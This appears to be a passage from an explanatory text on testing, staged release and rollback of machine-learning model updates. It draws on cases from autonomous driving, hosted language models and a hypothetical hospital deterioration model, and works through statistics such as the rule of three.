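Tests go out of date as the system changes. *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems* (Berglund, Grube and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Zenseact, a Swedish company that makes software for autonomous driving. Some teams train the models that detect objects, and other teams write the features that act on the detections, such as emergency braking. After a model team retrained a model, the feature teams' tests often failed. People then had to work out whether the new model was faulty or the test was too strict. The researchers interviewed nine employees and examined eight tests and six online discussions.

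Several tests required the car to act at a particular moment. A retrained model may detect an obstacle slightly earlier or later without making the car unsafe, so such a test needs a tolerance, for example 200 milliseconds either side of the 20-second mark. Seven of the eight tests had a tolerance, and 41 of the 56 updates to those seven changed it. Eleven people updated one test 14 times in nine months, and 13 of those updates changed the tolerance.

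Every such change can introduce a latent error. Suppose that after one retraining the car brakes at 20.3 seconds, and a tester judges this harmless and widens the tolerance to 0.4 seconds. After the next retraining it brakes at 20.5 seconds, and another tester widens the tolerance to 0.6. Each decision seems reasonable, but the test now allows a delay of 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 8 metres. Berglund and colleagues warn that too wide a tolerance can hide real faults. They would rather keep tests strict and accept some extra maintenance.

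It helps to base the tolerance on measurements. For one test, the company used a car with high-precision GPS to find an acceptable range of braking distances. That test needed only one update in five months, and the update didn't change the tolerance. A test of about the same age without such measurements needed ten updates. This compares only two tests at one company, and collecting the measurements can be expensive. In another case, a team widened a tolerance, but the test still failed for some colleagues because their hardware was different.

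Zenseact also tests some features with recorded model outputs, so that retraining can't make those tests fail. These tests catch faults in the braking software but miss any that come from the new model, and the recordings become outdated.

The hospital's test data can go out of date in the same way. If doctors change their definition of deterioration, some stored labels become wrong, and the test counts a new model's correct answers as errors. A maintainer might also add hard cases from the test to the training data. The new model may then pass because it was trained on the answers, and the test no longer shows how it handles similar patients.

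### When a supplier changes the model

A company that rents a language model over the internet may not know there is a new version to test. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that such companies write down what their product needs from the model, group their tests by risk, and hold back an update that fails in any group. In its example of a programming assistant, database code must pass more than 95 per cent of its tests, all structured output must have a valid format, and no code may violate the security rules. A single average could hide a failure in one group, as it largely did for arithmetic after the preference training described earlier.

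A company can hold back an update only if the supplier keeps the old version available. If the supplier replaces the model at the same address, the company can detect the change through testing only after users have been exposed to it.

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Code for databases and logins changed little between models, but output in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, changed more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. The extra data could break a program that expects the old format, even though a person might hardly notice it.

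The researchers also describe a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, although the model's name had not changed. They suggest that the supplier had changed something without saying so. The failure is weak evidence of a change, because a language model's answers vary at random. A prompt that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance of failing at least once in five runs. The researchers acknowledge that they set their pass marks by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough.

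Reducing the randomness would make testing easier, but *You've Changed* (2025) points out that many products need that randomness for more creative answers. The paper suggests monitoring hosted models continuously instead. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that runs whenever the supplier, the model version, the company's prompts or its document search changes. The tests check for broken constraints, such as new factual errors or a greater tendency to reveal private information, rather than requiring identical text.

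A newer model can be worse at a specific job even if it is better overall. *ReCatcher* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did up to 50 per cent worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing declarations and imports, the lines that introduce names and load other code. Companies have to repeat such tests often because the number of major language-model releases grew from two or three in 2020 to 15 to 18 in 2024, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025).

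### Looking for differences nobody expected

Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find changes that no existing test measures, such as the flattery in GPT-4o. In one approach, a language model compares the versions' behaviour and describes systematic differences in words. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved version of the first approach performed about as well as the second and usually described differences in more general terms.

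*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal representations of two models, even if they have different designs. The comparison requires access to the internals of both models, which a supplier has but its customers usually don't.

A description such as "praises the user more often" might have helped OpenAI's testers name what felt slightly off to them. But the method only lists differences, and people still have to decide which ones matter. It can also miss rare behaviour. If a new version does something strange in one answer in 10,000, a comparison of 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

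### Running silently, then for a few users

After these tests, the hospital can run the new version on current patients' data while staff see only the old version's output. This catches faults in the live system that stored cases don't reproduce, such as a data feed that sends values in a different unit. *TensorFlow-Serving* (2017) describes software that can keep both versions loaded and send the new one a copy of some of the traffic.

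Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested silent running as part of a staged procedure for updating a simulated robot's skills. Silent running exposed many regressions that tests in an isolated environment had missed (40 per cent, by the researchers' count). The robot completed 72.9 per cent of its tasks when they installed every new version immediately, and 67.4 per cent under the staged procedure. But with immediate installation, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60 per cent by the sixth round of updates, while the staged procedure had none.

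Silent running can't test anything that depends on people's reactions, such as whether nurses would ignore the new version's warnings. The two versions can also interfere with each other. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that if both use the same cache (a temporary store of recent results), the copied traffic can make the new version look faster than it is.

The next step is a staged release, or canary test. Kästner describes a typical sequence that starts with staff, volunteers and under 1 per cent of ordinary users, then expands to 5 per cent, 20 per cent and finally everyone. This shows how real users respond and limits how many people a bad update can harm.

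Maintainers have to measure the two versions separately. In Google's example, a new version receives 5 per cent of requests and fails on 20 per cent of those. The overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which staff could mistake for normal variation. Maintainers also have to compare the versions over the same period. If they compare Monday with the preceding weekend, they can't separate the effect of the update from the difference between the days. Weeks can differ too, and in the London screening study the recall rates varied considerably from one week to the next.

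Comparing two versions at the same time can still mislead if one version affects the other's results. In a hospital, extra warnings from the new version could take nurses away from patients assessed by the old version, so that both groups do worse.

A test with too few users can also mislead. Kästner imagines a program that writes minutes of meetings. Of 2,158 users given the old version, 15 per cent correct its minutes, compared with 10 per cent of 20 users given the new version. The new version's rate is a third lower, but it represents only two people. Even if the new version were no better, two or fewer of its 20 users would make corrections about 40 per cent of the time.

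### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose a new version completes a trial of $n$ cases without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

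If an update produces no failures in n independent test cases, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 cases without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 such cases, and at that rate a hospital group with 100,000 patients a year could still have 100 failures in that time.

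The cases must be independent, so 3,000 hourly assessments of the same 100 patients are much weaker evidence. The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the trial. If 60 of the 3,000 patients were pregnant, the failure rate for pregnant women could be as high as 5 per cent.

Rare outcomes make the bound much weaker. If 1 per cent of patients deteriorate, a trial of 3,000 includes only about 30 who do. Even if the new version flags all 30, it could still miss up to 10 per cent of such patients. To lower that figure to 1 per cent, the hospital would need 300 patients who deteriorate, or about 30,000 in all. If the hospital assesses 1,000 patients a day and uses the new version for 5 per cent of them, reaching that number would take about 600 days.

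Some labels also come late. If a model predicts death within six months, a one-month staged release could end before anyone can confirm a single prediction of survival. In Sadeghian and colleagues' simulations, labels arrive 800 cases late by default. A two-stage release then takes about 3,700 cases, including 1,600 that pass while the maintainer waits for labels. It takes about 6,390 cases to get from the start of the drift to full release. If conditions change again during that time, the new model is out of date before it is fully released.

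Until labels arrive, maintainers have to monitor indirect signs, such as complaints and the share of patients the model flags. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) noted that an automatic rollback needs a meaningful signal of quality, which is often unavailable. Disagreement between the versions is a poor signal. If conditions have changed greatly, a correct new model will disagree with an outdated one on most cases, and a rule against disagreement would reject it. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as a fault only if the new model also gives every case the same answer while the old one still varies its answers. This test catches a badly broken model but not one that has become slightly worse.

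Monitoring can fail too, so Kästner recommends regular fire drills in which testers introduce a fault and check whether an alert reaches the right people.

Staged release has its own drawback, since most users keep the outdated model in the meantime. Sadeghian and colleagues scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When one retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, removing the staged release, and with it the rollback, improved the score on 11 of 13 data streams. Even on a stream with deliberately corrupted data, where rollback should be most useful, their method did worse than simply retraining. But the score weights all errors equally, so the result is more relevant to a service that recommends films than to a hospital or car maker, which would accept many small errors to avoid one disaster.

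### Why a rollback can fail

When monitoring reveals a fault, the quickest fix is usually to return to the old version. If both versions are still running, engineers only have to redirect the traffic, although Google notes that running both takes twice the computing resources.

A restored model may no longer suit the data. Suppose the hospital's laboratory switched from reporting creatinine in micromoles to milligrams, and the maintainer retrained the model on the new values. If the maintainer now restores the old model, it will treat every creatinine result as far lower than it is. Drift causes a milder version of this problem, because the conditions that led the maintainer to replace the old model usually persist.

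Other parts of the system may depend on the new version of a model. For example, a document search may use a model to turn each document into a list of numbers and store the lists in an index. After an update, the maintainer rebuilds the index with the new model. If the maintainer later restores the old model but keeps the new index, the system compares numbers from two different models, and the search results become meaningless. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore recommends rolling back the whole configuration together. But the old index lacks any document added since the update, so someone has to process those documents again with the old model.

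Restoring the right files does not guarantee the same answers. According to *Beyond the Parameter Monolith*, the old behaviour returns only if the model's weights, the tokenizer, the token-selection settings and the conditions the program runs under are all unchanged. A company that rents its model may be unable to go back, because suppliers retire old versions.

Users may also have adapted to the new version. For them, a rollback after three months is another incompatible update of the kind Bansal and colleagues studied, though a rollback on the first day has little of this effect.

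In Qin and colleagues' simulations, rollback succeeded in about 80 per cent of the cases where a skill's behaviour drifted after activation. Their system was designed for rollback, so a team using a system that wasn't designed for it should expect problems and practise rollback on a copy beforehand. The team should also decide in advance what to do if rollback fails, such as working without the model for a few days.

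The cause of the fault determines what the maintainer should do after a rollback. If the input data were corrupted, retraining straight away would train another model on corrupted data. Sadeghian and colleagues block retraining in this case until 200 cases in a row look clean or a long waiting period ends. If the data were sound but the new model was poor, they allow another attempt sooner.

### Small updates or large ones

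Google favours frequent, small releases for ordinary software. When something breaks, engineers can find the cause more easily if the release contains one change rather than ten. A small release also takes less work to reverse, and corrections reach users sooner.

The argument is weaker for retraining than for a new threshold or a repaired data feed. Adding even a few examples means training the model again, and the experiments with different random starts showed how many answers retraining alone can change.

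Updating less often leaves more time to test each version. A team that releases daily can't give each version a week's trial if it follows Google's advice not to run more than one staged release at a time. If the hospital wants 3,000 patients in each trial and the new version assesses 50 a day, each trial takes 60 days, so the hospital can make at most six updates a year. With fewer updates, users also relearn the system less often, and the team goes through any legal approval fewer times.

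Small losses from frequent updates can also add up to a large one that no single test detects. Suppose a team accepts any version that does at most one percentage point worse than the previous one on the hard cases. After 12 monthly updates, the model could be 12 points worse without failing the test. The team can prevent this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

The pace of updates should depend largely on how quickly the correct answers arrive. If the maintainers of a web service learn within minutes whether its answers were right, they can test and release small updates every day. A hospital that waits months for outcomes has good reason to retrain rarely and test each version for longer. It should still release urgent repairs separately, such as correcting a wrong unit, which the maintainer can check the same day.
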